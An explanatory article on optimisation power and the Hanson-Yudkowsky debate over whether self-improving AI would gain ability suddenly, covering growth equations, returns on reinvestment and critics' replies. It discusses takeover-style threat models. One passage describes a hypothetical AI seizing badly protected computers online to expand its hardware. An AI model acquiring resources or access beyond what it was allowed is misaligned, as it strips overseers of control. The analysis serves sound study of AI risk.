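# Measuring optimisation power across domains, and whether abstract arguments support claims of sudden AI capability gains

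## The dispute and its basic ideas

Optimisation power, a quantity the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, describes how strongly a mind, or anything that works like one, steers events towards outcomes that rank high among its preferences. Yudkowsky meant it to cover natural selection, people and computer programs. He used the ideas behind it to argue that an AI able to improve its own design would probably far surpass human ability within weeks or hours. The economist Robin Hanson argued against him at length that year, and the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated parts of the dispute with him in 2021.

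The dispute mixes a way of measuring ability with a forecast of how fast ability will grow, though a reader can accept either and reject the other. The participants also disagree about what sort of evidence could settle the matter.

### How the dispute unfolded

The idea of a machine that improves itself faster and faster predates the dispute. Yudkowsky credits it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that a clever mind could make itself cleverer and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's own contribution was to describe the process in terms of optimisation. He sketched the idea in June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and Hanson answered the same day. Yudkowsky set out the basic notion in September in *Optimization* (2008), and explained how one might quantify it in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post of 27 October.

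The main debate ran through November and December of that year, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for the sudden rise, imitating the sound of an explosion.) Both men thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that almost nothing before it would match its impact and risk. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Hanson also expected the first machine minds to be emulations, software copies of real human brains, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. Today's leading AI systems are instead neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data.

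Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

Ngo and Yudkowsky revisited the old argument in a written conversation in 2021, after neural networks had changed the debate. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself. Yudkowsky replied that his argument still held for its subject, and that researchers had first made rapid progress by a duller method, using large amounts of computing power. Ngo also thought Christiano had a strong case that AI would advance considerably before self-improvement took over. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares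 Yudkowsky's forecast with a gradual one modelled on industrialisation, in which each invention led to others over decades and no single moment marked the change.

The question has since become practical. AI developers now use AI systems for part of their research, so a limited kind of self-improvement, still directed by people, is under way and can be measured.

### Hitting small targets

Yudkowsky's stock example of optimisation is a Toyota Corolla. Almost every other way of arranging its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would produce no vehicle at all, and even shuffling only the air conditioner's parts would nearly always result in a car that drivers like less. The designers hit a tiny target in a vast space of possibilities. An optimisation process is anything that reliably does this, whether or not it is conscious or has a plan. Natural selection qualifies because, over many generations, it yields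 organisms that are very good at reproducing, which chance alone would practically never assemble.

The description is useful when the goal is easier to predict than the steps. Someone playing Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, can be fairly sure of losing without knowing which moves it will make. *Optimization* points out that billiard balls can't be predicted this way, because one normally has to follow every collision to know where they will stop.

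Defining a target requires a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, called a preference ordering. Suppose a diner prefers fish to soup and soup to salad. This ordering doesn't show how much more the diner likes fish than soup, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the diner can have soup for certain or flip a coin for fish or salad. If fish is worth 10 to the diner, soup 9 and salad 0, the coin flip is worth 5 on average, so the diner should take the soup. If soup is worth only 1, the diner should flip the coin, even though the ordering is the same. A utility function assigns such numbers to outcomes. Only the ratios of the differences between these numbers matter, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

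Yudkowsky's basic measure requires only a preference ordering over outcomes. He uses a utility function to judge plans with uncertain results. He concedes that neither people nor evolution has fully consistent preferences, so the description is an approximation. If gene A displaces gene B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, he does not count this cycle as optimisation.

### Baselines and bits

A result is impressive only compared with what would have happened anyway. The baseline distribution gives the probability each outcome would have had if the optimiser had done nothing or been absent. Optimisation power is how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would be under that baseline.

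For example, someone who answers ten true-or-false questions by tossing a coin has one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right, because each question halves the chance. Each halving counts as one bit, so a perfect score is worth 10 bits. Nine right answers are worth only about 6.5 bits. There are ten ways to get exactly nine right and one way to get all ten, so the coin-tosser has 11 chances in 1,024 of getting at least nine. A result worth 20 bits would happen by chance about one time in a million.

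The score depends on the baseline as well as on the student. Suppose a classmate who gets each question right nine times in ten would otherwise have taken the quiz. That classmate would get a perfect score about 35% of the time, so the same ten right answers now count for only about 1.5 bits. Yudkowsky noticed a similar effect in how people talk about AI. They take for granted whatever any human can do without effort, so they think a program that has only just reached that level has achieved nothing.

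Other writers use "optimization power" differently. In the equation that *Superintelligence 6* takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it is the effort that goes into making a system smarter. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) attach the phrase to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Yudkowsky's quantity measures the result regardless of the effort, so he does not equate it with intelligence. He defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, which also depends on the resources used. By these definitions, evolution is powerful but stupid. It made the butterfly, which no engineer can yet do, but it needed a planet and an immense stretch of time.

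### Abstraction and self-improvement

"Optimisation" is an abstraction, a concept that groups different things so that knowing about some helps to predict the others. In the 2008 debate, Hanson used a hammer to show that the useful abstraction depends on the purpose. Its weight and volume help to predict how hard it is to carry, while its texture and colour help to predict whether it would look good on a wall. A decorator might therefore group a hammer with a mask, while a mover might see nothing in common between them, and neither grouping is the true one. Yudkowsky worried that people can build a conclusion into a grouping without arguing for it. He thought that anyone who uses one word for the arrival of human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has already nearly settled the argument.

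Recursive self-improvement is when a system improves the process that improves it. *Hard Takeoff*, one of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, compares it to reinvesting the income from a bond. If someone puts £100 into a bond that pays 5% a year and spends the interest, the bond and the payments total £350 after fifty years. If they instead use each payment to buy more bonds at the same rate, the total is about £1,147.

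People do something like this when they use tools to make better tools, and Yudkowsky often heard the objection that humanity has been improving itself all along, but he meant something narrower. Farming and science changed what people know and how many of them could spend their time inventing, but not how the brain itself works. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could install it in itself, and would then work on the next problem, including the next improvement, with a different mind. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about whether that difference would matter as much in practice as he expected.

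### The sudden-gain claim

Yudkowsky stated the claim most exactly on 1 December 2008, when he wrote that at some point in the development of AI, "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting system would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. "Local" means that the rise happens in one AI or one project while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast" and that Hanson objected to "local". Hanson, projecting from past growth, thought the world economy might some day double every week to every month, but he expected a large part of society to share in the rise.

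Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that he had never claimed AI would reach human-level generality through self-improvement, only that self-improvement would take it much further once it was advanced enough. Ten days after giving a timescale of weeks or hours, he wrote that his argument would still hold if the rise in capability took two years. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives his range as a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

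The word "sudden" covers a wide range of timescales in this dispute. A rise in AI capability that lasts two years still counts as a foom for Yudkowsky, but Bostrom's scheme classes it as a "moderate" takeoff, since he reserves "fast" for minutes to days. *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the forum LessWrong, counts self-improvement over years or decades as "soft". People can therefore expect the same two-year rise and believe that they disagree, or use the same word without noticing that they expect different things.

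### Three questions that need separate answers

One question is whether a given amount of optimisation power means the same thing in different tasks. Ten bits on a quiz and ten bits in a chess game are equally improbable under their baselines, but they may not take equal ability, and someone who can do one may not be able to do the other. Hanson asked early on how the quantity differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve things that were unlikely beforehand. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. He also granted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, but he valued the measure as an ideal against which to compare practical methods.

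A separate question is whether more reasoning ability brings rapid gains. Even a perfect scale of optimisation power would not settle this, because measuring a system's current ability does not show how fast that ability will grow. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that can redesign itself would improve very quickly. Hanson thinks that minds, like cities, improve through many small changes that nobody can rush.

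However, calling a rise sudden requires some measure of what is rising. If a system that used to hit targets of one in a thousand starts to hit targets of one in a million, it is correct to say either that its score in bits has doubled, from 10 to 20, or that the improbability of its results has gone up a thousandfold. Hanson and Yudkowsky ran into the same trouble near the end of their debate, when they argued about the size of a rise before agreeing on what was rising. Hanson estimated that the scenario required ability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said this did not sound right, and suggested some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by a rise of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had molecular nanotechnology. Hanson then explained that he was counting total capacity to do things, "something like economic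 product".

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an abstract argument or the historical record could settle the question. Hanson trusted concepts from the study of economic growth because researchers had tried them out on many cases over decades. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes because he thought past trends depended on human brains, which an AI would replace. He acknowledged that his view of optimisation supported only loose, qualitative conclusions, and recalled his surprise when Hanson proposed checking his theory against measured growth rates, which he had never thought of doing. His forecast therefore does not rest on any calculation in bits, so showing that optimisation power cannot be compared across tasks would not refute it, and a working scale of optimisation power would not by itself prove it.

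## The case that self-improving AI would gain ability suddenly

Yudkowsky based his forecast on the history of life and technology. In his June 2008 sketch, he argued that evolution and human culture had produced increasingly impressive results while the process behind those results hardly changed. An AI that could redesign itself would change the process too, and he thought this would break every earlier trend.

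### Products and the processes behind them

Yudkowsky used "object level" for the things an optimisation process produces and "meta level" for the process itself. In evolution, the object level includes cats, butterflies and dinosaurs, and the meta level consists of mutation, recombination and selection, which are much simpler than a cat's anatomy.

Evolution builds on its own products. Once animals have eyes, for example, a mutation that sharpens them can spread, but sharper eyes don't change how mutation and selection work. Similarly, each scientific discovery makes others possible, but researchers still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky compared this unchanging part to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which can't alter it.

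To explain why progress could speed up even though the optimiser worked at a roughly constant rate, he pictured someone jumping from island to island in a sea where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper reaches better and better islands without getting any better at jumping.

Cells, DNA and sexual reproduction are among the few products of evolution that changed how evolution itself worked, and biologists divide the history of life into periods around them. Yudkowsky was struck by how simple these changes were. He thought a good programmer would come up with ideas like storing information apart from the moving parts, or shuffling the genes of two parents, in the first ten minutes. He reasoned that if such basic improvements to a crude optimiser could open a new epoch, improving the optimiser must be worth far more than improving any one product.

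Human history has similar turning points. What a cat learns is lost when it dies, but language and writing let people pass their skills on, so later generations could add to them. With science, people then developed better ways to find things out. But even these inventions left the brain mostly unchanged. For example, the person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, did not start thinking that way as a result.

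These epochs are weaker evidence than they seem, because biologists remember sex and DNA for their large consequences, and nobody has counted the changes to heredity that made no difference. The record therefore shows that changing the optimiser can have enormous effects, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Folding the graph in on itself

People usually plot progress as achievements against years, but Yudkowsky wanted to plot achievements against the optimisation that went into them. The two graphs have the same shape while the optimiser works at a steady rate, because every year adds the same amount of work. Their shapes would differ for a self-improving AI, because this year's results would increase the work it could do next year. Yudkowsky called this folding the graph in on itself.

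*Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky's post in his book with Hanson, traces the steps behind an ordinary achievement such as a bridge. Evolution shaped the human brain, people used their brains to develop the scientific method, science taught them how gravity works, and engineers used that knowledge to design the bridge. The later steps have almost no effect on the earlier ones, because no engineer has used what they learned from a bridge to rewire their own brain. An AI that improved its own memory would be using the product of its intelligence to improve that intelligence directly.

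Yudkowsky did not expect every self-improving system to gain ability suddenly. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a computer, can optimise its own code and run perhaps 50% faster, but it then has nothing left to improve. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, also stalled after a few rounds. Yudkowsky thought an early AI would stall too unless its programmers kept improving it, but that it would eventually become good enough for each improvement to help it find more.

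### The growth equation

Yudkowsky also expressed the idea as a substitution. Suppose the results of a fixed optimiser follow some curve y = f(t), where t is time. Folding the graph in on itself turns this into

dy/dt = f(y)

so the speed of progress now depends on how far progress has already gone. If the original curve was a straight line, y = m·t, the new equation is dy/dt = m·y, and its solution is exponential, like the growth of a bond whose interest buys more bonds. He warned that nobody could really describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like this. They do show what follows from different assumptions, though, and one simple family covers the main cases:

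dy/dt = c·yᵏ

Here y is ability, c sets the pace, and k determines how strongly current ability affects the rate of progress. When ability doubles, progress becomes 2ᵏ times as fast. The table gives results for an ability that starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 0.1 a year.

| k | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 | 11 |
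| ½ | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite since year 10 | infinite since year 10 |

With k = 0, ability has no effect on the speed of progress, so growth is linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With k = ½, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Ability grows by more every year, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. With k = 1, growth is exponential, and ability doubles every 6.9 years.

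When k is above 1, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. With k = 2, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats the equation's prediction of infinite ability at a finite date as a sign that the equation will stop fitting reality some time before then. He also points out that the equation assumes instant feedback, whereas developers need time to design and train each new system. If this time, which Ord calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, ability never becomes infinite at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last.

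Ability could still rise suddenly without becoming infinite. Suppose each new system's ability equals its predecessor's ability plus the square of that ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If each generation takes six months, ability rises more than a thousandfold in two years.

### Whether the curve must be flat or explosive

Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving system "should either flatline or blow up". He thought progress would stay moderate only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

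The growth equation doesn't support such a sharp choice. For any k between 0 and 1, ability keeps rising without limit, although the doublings get further apart. Ability levels off only if something outside the equation limits it, such as the compiler's limited stock of possible improvements. Values of k near 1 are also hard to tell apart for a long time. With the starting figures from the table, ability after 20 years is 6.2 if k is 0.9, 7.4 if k is 1 and 9.3 if k is 1.1. The last curve becomes infinite, but only after a century. So the claim holds only if k is well away from 1, and whether the gain is sudden also depends on the pace c.

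Yudkowsky had a better model for his claim in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which describes the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If it is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. Fermi had calculated that the factor would pass 1 with the reactor's 57th layer. When his team pulled out the last control rod, the factor reached 1.0006 and the neutron count began to double every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the count would have levelled off.

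The same arithmetic applies to improvements that lead to other improvements. Suppose a team makes ten improvements to an AI, and each leads to half of another on average. The ten bring five more, then two and a half, and the total never goes above 20. If each instead leads to 1.01 others, the total grows without limit, so in this model the process either stops or runs away.

Even so, the range between fizzling out and exploding is not that narrow. If each improvement leads to 0.99 others, ten initial improvements grow to a total of a thousand before the process stops. A factor fixed slightly above 1 produces exponential growth from round to round, which matches k = 1 in the growth equation rather than the explosive cases. Yudkowsky also recognised an important difference between an AI and a uranium pile. An AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so its multiplication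 factor would change as it used up some ideas and discovered others.

The factor also doesn't determine the speed by itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that Fermi's pile grew slowly because it relied on a small share of neutrons that come out late. A pile that reached a factor of 1.0006 without those late neutrons would have doubled its reaction rate every tenth of a second. For an AI, the equivalent delay is the time each round of improvement takes. An AI that can rewrite its software in an afternoon could gain ability much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory, even if each round helps both equally.

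### Why Yudkowsky expected an explosion

He reasoned mainly from what fixed optimisers had achieved. Brains improved at a steady or slightly increasing rate under roughly constant pressure from natural selection. Human brains then stayed much the same for thousands of years, yet technology grew exponentially or a little faster. He argued that if unchanging brains can produce exponential progress, improving brains should produce faster progress.

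If technology grows exponentially while researchers' ability stays constant, the rate of progress in the growth equation is proportional to y. If researchers' ability also rises in proportion to y, the rate becomes proportional to y times y, and k is 2. Even if their ability rises only with the square root of y, k is 1.5. If it rises only with the logarithm of y, growth is still faster than exponential, but ability no longer becomes infinite in finite time. In this form, the argument is strong if researchers of constant ability would indeed produce exponential growth in technology.

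Yudkowsky was suspicious of critics' assumption that returns would begin to diminish just as machines took over the research. He also asked why progress should level off near human ability instead of far above it. Evolution, which has no foresight, had met no obvious barrier on the way to the human brain. But he admitted that evolution might be a poor guide, because an intelligent designer could use up the easy improvements quickly and then face diminishing returns that evolution had never met.

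In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, Hanson pressed him on the mathematics. Hanson wrote that if adding recursion meant adding a power to the growth equation, it was an open question which AIs would do so. Yudkowsky had just said that most would not, because a system whose output is flat or limited gains nothing when that output is fed back into it.

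Yudkowsky named some results that would count against his view. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, also in his book with Hanson, he ruled out an AI that improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever human and then stopped. He also ruled out one that its programmers pushed steadily past human level without its ever understanding its own workings and taking off. He thought smooth progress up to average human ability was possible but unlikely, and said it would count somewhat against his view. He later conceded that neural networks had become general sooner than he had argued in the debate.

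### Other sources of a sudden rise

Besides recursion, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could gain ability suddenly by acquiring more hardware. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the changes it has already identified. It could rent far more computers, or take over badly protected ones on the internet. Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast, which would still cut the fifty years to five. Every later improvement would also run on the larger system. By contrast, he wrote, the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

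He thought speed might provide another jump. Computer chips in 2008 could perform about two billion steps a second, while a nerve cell fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Programmers didn't know how to turn this speed into good thinking. If they learned how, an AI might quickly start to think much faster than people.

Insight could also make progress uneven. Yudkowsky used the word for knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He expected the sharpest rise once an AI could work out new theories of AI, as human researchers do, as well as rewrite its own code. Hanson replied that insights differ enormously in scope, and that most probably help with only a few problems.

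The claim that the rise would happen in one AI instead of spreading through the economy needs a separate argument, and Yudkowsky's was that improvements are hard to transfer. Two AIs with different designs store knowledge in different forms, and a change to one's code may be useless to the other. He accepted that developers might sell a few general algorithms, but he expected most gains to stay inside the system that made them. People would benefit least, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

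### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted to state the problem more formally, so he proposed studying "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a system gains when it uses its present ability to get faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms. Economists ask a similar question about a company that reinvests its profits.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", work on better AI brings only logarithmic returns. A million units of work might then produce 6 units of improvement. Adding those 6 units to the original million raises the return to about 6.000003, so reinvesting them achieves almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's research and the economy grows faster, but no single system dominates. An "intelligence explosion" is the sudden rise in ability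 he had described in 2008.

His evidence did not all point the same way:

- Giving a chess program exponentially more computing power made it only steadily better. Yet better algorithms had let Deep Rybka 3, a later program, score about 500 points above Deep Blue on the standard chess rating while using roughly a fifth of the computing power.
- The chipmaker Intel had spent exponentially more on research and factories, but its chips had improved even faster than its spending had grown.
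- The world's scientists had doubled their output of papers about every 27 years. Meanwhile, one measure of US productivity growth had fallen from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards.
- A mutation that gives a 3% advantage would take about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a complicated mechanism in a day.

Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of growth covered all these cases. He objected to choosing whichever example looked most like AI and projecting its curve forward. He wanted people to propose explicit return curves and say which observed facts would refute them. A theory of chess progress, for example, would have to explain improvement as the result of computing power and programmers' time, rather than just extend a trend line.

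He used computer chips to show how such a test might work. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued this trend at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. He thought the pace must depend on the engineers, not the calendar. If computing speed doubles in 18 months, and the researchers run on the computers they improve, the next doubling should take nine months and the one after that four and a half. Speed would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky didn't believe the figures, but he thought the acceleration was real. He argued that anyone who said chips would become too hard to improve would also have to explain how human engineers had managed exponential progress.

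One explanation is that the number of engineers was growing too. Ord describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which ideas get harder to find, but technology still grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every three years, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. AI then takes over the work on a fixed stock of computers, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. What happens next depends on how fast efficiency grew while humans did the research, even if that growth was always exponential. If efficiency had doubled every 18 months, k is 1.5 and growth explodes. If it had doubled every six years, k is 0 and growth becomes linear.

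Past exponential progress is therefore not enough to support Yudkowsky's conclusion. In this model, k is above 1 only if the technology has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. His figures for Intel meet that condition. The figures for science as a whole suggest that effort has grown faster than results, although he suspected that social problems in research were wasting much of the extra effort. For AI, whether k is above 1 depends on the returns to research, which people can try to measure.

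### How much of the argument needs a measure of ability

Several steps in the argument require only a feedback loop and an ordinary quantity that can be counted. A system with ten thousand times as many computers can run more experiments, and researchers who think twice as fast finish sooner. Both claims can be understood without measuring optimisation power. The distinction between object level and meta level doesn't require any numbers.

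The evidence from evolution is harder to use without a scale. Yudkowsky argued that returns had not diminished, since *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*. The comparison is informative only if the two steps were improvements of similar size. Yudkowsky himself noted in a footnote that biologists may have given *Homo erectus* its own name simply because it lived so long ago, in which case the similar intervals would be little evidence about ability.

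The graph of optimisation put in against products that come out also needs units on both axes. Bits of optimisation power could in principle serve as those units, but Yudkowsky admitted in 2013 that the smallness of the target a search hits "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". He suggested that it might be wiser to reason about growth in observable quantities.

Even the value of k depends on the choice of scale. Ord's example is chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The same progress gives k = 0 when measured in Elo and k = 1 when measured in odds. Bits are also logarithmic, so they raise the same problem.

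If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm, so switching between these scales can't remove the infinity. But it can make any finite stretch of progress look steady or explosive. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would soon produce technology that humans would need decades to develop. His prediction avoids this problem because it compares two lengths of time.

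## The case that better reasoning need not bring rapid gains

Hanson expected machines to eventually do almost all mental work better than people, but he doubted that one small project could reach that level far ahead of everyone else. Later critics went further and questioned how much even a brilliant mind can achieve without the right culture, data and equipment.

### Ability as a collection of parts

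Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean how well something performs mental tasks, averaged over many of them. He thinks the human brain performs well because it has evolved many useful parts, or modules, and most tasks use several at once. Programmers have likewise spent decades building libraries of software modules. A machine that outperformed people on mental tasks in general would need better versions of thousands of modules, and Hanson sees no single change a designer could make that would improve them all.

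He imagines someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions and sites.

One objection is that people who do well in one kind of mental test tend to do well in others, which suggests that a single ability lies behind them all. Hanson answers that this pattern would appear even if the modules varied independently. If a brain has 100 modules and each task uses a random 50 of them, any two tasks will share about 25. People's scores on the two tasks will then have a correlation of about 0.5, even though nothing in the brain corresponds to general intelligence.

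In 2011 Hanson made the same point with a parody in which someone discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and then uses those advantages to improve the theory. Hardly anyone would expect this person to take over the world, because "better" covers too many unrelated things for one theory to improve them all. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is nearly as broad. He returned to the theme with Hanania in a 2023 podcast, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*.

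Critics of the parody objected that a good cup of tea and a good car have no common cause, whereas different kinds of thinking may share mechanisms such as memory and learning. The Astral Codex Ten essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the word "intelligence" without assuming that it names a single thing. For example, the claim that Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother summarises many predictions, such as that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights, and it is useful because these abilities tend to go together. The "bitter lesson" comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods which exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten programs built on human expertise.

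Language models support that reply. Their developers train a single network to predict text, and with more data and computing power it gets better at translation, arithmetic and programming, though nobody has written a module for any of them. Hanson left AI research in about 1994. In his nine years there, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. His view fits the hand-built software of that period better than it fits these networks, but his claim that ability depends on a mass of detail has held up well. The networks learn that detail from an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson had also observed that good ideas in software often become practical only when hardware gets cheaper.

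In March 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson restated his case in *AI risk, again*. In a note added a few days later, he considered the suggestion that text-predicting systems could match human performance with enough data and hardware. He replied that a rapid rise would also require a system to be very good at designing and testing alternatives to itself, and that even then it might not succeed.

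### Small innovations in a large economy

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to use its tools to improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

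Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people had ever been so far ahead with such a useful technology. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved Engelbart's project, because tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

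Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Hanson and Yudkowsky record that he put most weight on what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of what it works with. A computer mouse adds little recursivity because it doesn't change the programmer's brain. Hanson said he didn't see why AIs would build on their successes any more than human teams with tools do. Engelbart's case doesn't settle the disagreement, because although it shows that a long lead in tools may come to nothing, his tools did only a small part of the team's thinking.

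Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far a leader can pull ahead of its rivals, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and added some of his own. For example, a leader gains more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less when information leaks to rivals or when firms need one another's products. Hanson thought that leaks explained why farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, when one form apparently eliminated every other. So far, rivals have usually matched a leading AI model within months, which fits his view, although none of those leads came from a system that was improving itself without people.

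Suppose a project starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's productive capacity, and the rest of the world keeps doubling its capacity every fifteen years. To catch up within a year, the project must double its capacity about every 27 days, and to catch up within six weeks, about every three days. Hanson doesn't deny that better software helps people write better software, but he objects that this helps everyone, so the project grows along with its rivals unless it benefits far more than they do. It can keep its improvements secret, but then it gives up the income from selling them.

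In *AI risk, again*, Hanson lists what else has to happen. The project must keep its key innovation from everyone else throughout the rise, and the resulting system must be far smarter than people in nearly all important areas. The system must also manage its own enormous internal organisation extremely well and, unlike a mere tool, have its own plans and goals. Hanson concedes that all this is logically possible but thinks it is far removed from past experience, in which much of the world advanced along with even the largest innovations.

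*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply posted the same year, answers these points by arguing that a superintelligence would be capable enough to build its own economy from scratch and easily coordinate its own parts. One commenter objected that an AI has these abilities only after it has pulled ahead, so the abilities can't explain how it pulled ahead or why its owners failed to notice. This objection is right about the early stages, which are what Hanson doubts.

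The reply is stronger on coordination. Hanson treats large organisations as a kind of superintelligence, and their internal conflicts limit what they can do. But training adjusts every part of a neural network towards the same objective, which a company can't do with its employees. That advantage applies within one network, and many copies working on different jobs could still get in one another's way.

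Hanson's book *The Age of Em* also briefly lists fifteen reasons for doubt, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in full in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Several concern the sources of progress. For instance, Hanson claims that most economic progress does not come from basic research, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites give much weaker support than his confident wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

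Hanson repeated his point about small steps in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He has pointed out that citations are spread about as unevenly in one academic field as in another, so AI doesn't seem to depend unusually heavily on rare breakthroughs. Citations are a rough guide, though, because they count how often researchers mention a paper, not how much its idea improves a system.

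### Chollet on situations and culture

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, argued that a brain is only one part of what lets a person solve problems. He thought every intelligence suits a particular situation. The human brain, for example, is adapted to a human body and to life among other humans, and Chollet doubted that it would survive long in an octopus's body. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method outperforms any other on average across all possible problems.

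Chollet argued that most of a person's ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop ordinary human abilities, and most people with extremely high IQs never do anything extraordinary. He concluded that civilisation would limit a very clever AI just as it limits a very clever person.

He added that science already builds on its own results, yet its progress has not been explosive. In his judgement, physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, although far more people worked on it in the later period.

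In a reply published the same year, Yudkowsky pointed out that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, and that events in most of those worlds follow no pattern. The real world is far more orderly, so a method that works on one problem often works on others. Human brains evolved among people who hunted, gathered and made stone tools, and the same brains later designed spacecraft. Yudkowsky agreed that a brain needs a suitable environment, but not that the environment accounts for most of its ability, since a chimpanzee brought up among people doesn't learn physics.

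He found another example in the game of Go that year. The AI company DeepMind built a program called AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and none of the knowledge people had accumulated in well over two thousand years of play. It learned by playing about 4.9 million games against itself. After three days it won by 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

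This is strong evidence against the idea that a machine can progress only as fast as the culture around it. The evidence doesn't extend to every subject, because a computer can play a game of Go in moments and use the rules to determine who won, while a chemist has to wait for a reaction.

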